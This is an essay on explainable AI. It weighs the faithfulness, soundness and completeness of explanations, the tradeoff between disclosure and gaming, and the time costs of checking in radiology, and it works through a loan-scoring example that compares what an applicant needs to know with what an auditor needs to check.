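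According to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, people often reach an answer by quick intuition and justify it afterwards by slower reasoning. The justification may still show that the answer is right, even though it doesn't describe how the person found it. An AI could similarly guess that a maze has a way out and draw a path afterwards. If the path led to the exit without crossing a wall, it would prove the answer correct, despite being a false account of how the AI reached it. A list of all the parameters in a large linear model is faithful to how the model works, but nobody could use it to check a single answer.

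Specifying who wants the explanation resolves most of this dispute. A developer with a false explanation of the knee model will repair the wrong thing. A loan applicant with a false counterfactual may pay off a debt and still not get the loan. Both need to know something about the model, so an unfaithful explanation is no use to them, whereas the person in the maze only needs to know whether there is a way out.

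The two teams do disagree about a user who checks one decision against her own expertise, a use that Krutský and colleagues consider. The maze seems to be a counterexample to their claim that faithfulness is essential in every case. They could reply that a path drawn afterwards is evidence for the answer rather than an explanation of the AI, but the path helps the user either way.

However, Fok and Weld's argument covers fewer cases than it seems to. Faithfulness is irrelevant only when the explanation is enough to show whether the model's answer is right, and they think explanations seldom are. An explanation that can't do this may still reveal that the model reached its answer for a bad reason. In their own example, a doctor should be suspicious when a lung cancer model highlights something outside the lung. But the highlight is a good reason for suspicion only if it is faithful, and an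 unfaithful heatmap could hide the fault by highlighting a spot inside the lung. So faithfulness still matters for most medical decisions, even if it isn't enough.

### Short explanations and complete ones

To keep an explanation readable, a designer may have to simplify it or leave things out. Kulesza and colleagues call an explanation sound if everything in it is true of the system, and complete if it describes all of the system. They tested both properties on 17 people without a background in computer science, who listened to up to eight songs that a music recommender chose.

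The recommender picked songs with the help of 100 decision trees and explained each choice on paper. The soundest explanations showed a sample of these trees, and the least sound replaced them with a simple rule about one feature, such as loudness. The most complete explanations included an overview of the whole process and listed 15 listeners with similar tastes, while the least complete listed five and had no overview. One group received explanations that were high in both soundness and completeness, one received medium explanations, and two received explanations that were high in only one of the two.

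Three of the four people with the best mental models had received the fullest explanations, while most of the medium group scored near the bottom. The researchers had expected the fullest explanations to overwhelm people and the medium ones to be the best compromise. People whose explanations were sound but incomplete also did badly. Those with complete but unsound explanations thought they were the most worth the effort, but this group also gave the three lowest trust ratings. One person in it couldn't understand why loudness kept coming up in the explanations.

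Each group had only four or five people, so these results are suggestive at best. Kulesza and colleagues advise designers to reduce soundness and keep completeness when users find full explanations too much work. This might be reasonable for songs, but it would be dangerous for the knee model, because a simplified rule about the joint could replace the true account of the tag.

Other research seems to favor shorter explanations. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019) contrasts Kulesza and colleagues' result with the apartment experiments, in which a longer display made the model harder to predict. One likely reason for the difference is that the apartment model's longer display added more numbers of the same kind, while the recommender's included an overview of how the parts worked together. People rarely consulted the overview, but half of those who did described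 the process correctly, a higher share than for any other part of the explanation. Participants also had sessions of up to two hours, much more time than a radiologist has for an X-ray.

Long explanations in ordinary prose have another drawback. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites research in which people tended to believe long, plausible explanations without examining them closely.

A designer can also keep an explanation short and state what it leaves out. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) warns that users may distrust an explanation with known gaps, and suggests telling them how far it generalizes. A hospital could write under a heatmap that the colors apply only to this image and that the model may rely on different features in others.

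### Openness, gaming and secrecy

Companies may want to disclose enough to satisfy the law without helping people manipulate their systems. Openness can also make people less willing to accept a system. Langer and colleagues describe an experiment in which extra information about an automated hiring system made it seem more transparent but less acceptable. That would satisfy a regulator who wanted transparency but hurt a company that wanted acceptance. The drop in acceptance may still be reasonable, because the information may have given people a good reason to object.

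The harm from gaming depends on what people can do with the information. A borrower who learns that her debt counts against her can pay it off, which lowers the risk the bank cares about. A student who learns how long exam software lets him look away can cheat within that limit without being flagged. It therefore makes sense to tell people about factors like debt and to show details like the time limit only to auditors.

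A similar division is possible when the formula is a trade secret. A court or authority can inspect it, and the applicant can rely on the inspector's judgment or on a cryptographic proof.

### Time spent checking

Krutský and colleagues note that better explanations usually take longer to compute. In a hospital, the time a person spends checking may matter more. Suppose that the knee model is wrong about 5% of images, and that a careful check takes 60 seconds and catches half of the errors. If the radiologist checks every image, each error she catches takes

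60 / (0.05 × 0.5) = 2,400 seconds,

or 40 minutes. Now suppose that a warning appears on a fifth of the images, and that these contain four-fifths of the errors. The error rate among them is

0.05 × 0.8 / 0.2 = 0.20,

so if she checks only those, each error she catches takes

60 / (0.20 × 0.5) = 600 seconds,

or 10 minutes. But she now catches only 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of all errors instead of 50%. The hospital saves most of the checking time, and one more error in ten gets past the radiologist. No explanation method can decide whether that is acceptable.

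### One refusal, two readers

A bank that refuses a loan may have to explain itself to both the applicant and an auditor. Suppose that it uses the formula from the section on verification, with amounts in thousands of euros,

score = 2 × income − debt − 3 × max(0, income − 50),

and approves anyone who scores at least 80. An applicant with an income of 42 and a debt of 14 scores 84 − 14 = 70.

In Krutský and colleagues' framework, the applicant needs an explanation that is intuitive and that she can act on. The bank could tell her that an income of 47 would have been enough, since 94 − 14 = 80. This is short and true. But she may take it to mean that a higher income is always better. If she finds a job that pays 60 and applies again with the same debt, her score will be

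120 − 14 − 30 = 76,

and the bank will refuse her again. A range would prevent this. With her debt, any income from 47 to 56 is enough, and saying so takes only a few more words. It also reveals that the bank penalizes higher incomes, which is a reason for the bank to prefer the single figure.

The auditor needs to check the whole system. Thousands of letters with single figures might not help her, because the bank could advise people with low incomes to earn more and people with high incomes to reduce their debts, and these letters would all be true without revealing the fault. If she can run the model, she can keep the debt at 14, raise the income from 50 to 60, and see that something is wrong when the score falls from 86 to 76.

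The bank should therefore give the applicant a range and the auditor access to the model. The applicant can't check whether her range is true, but the auditor can check for her by running the model on a sample of past applicants and comparing the results with their letters.
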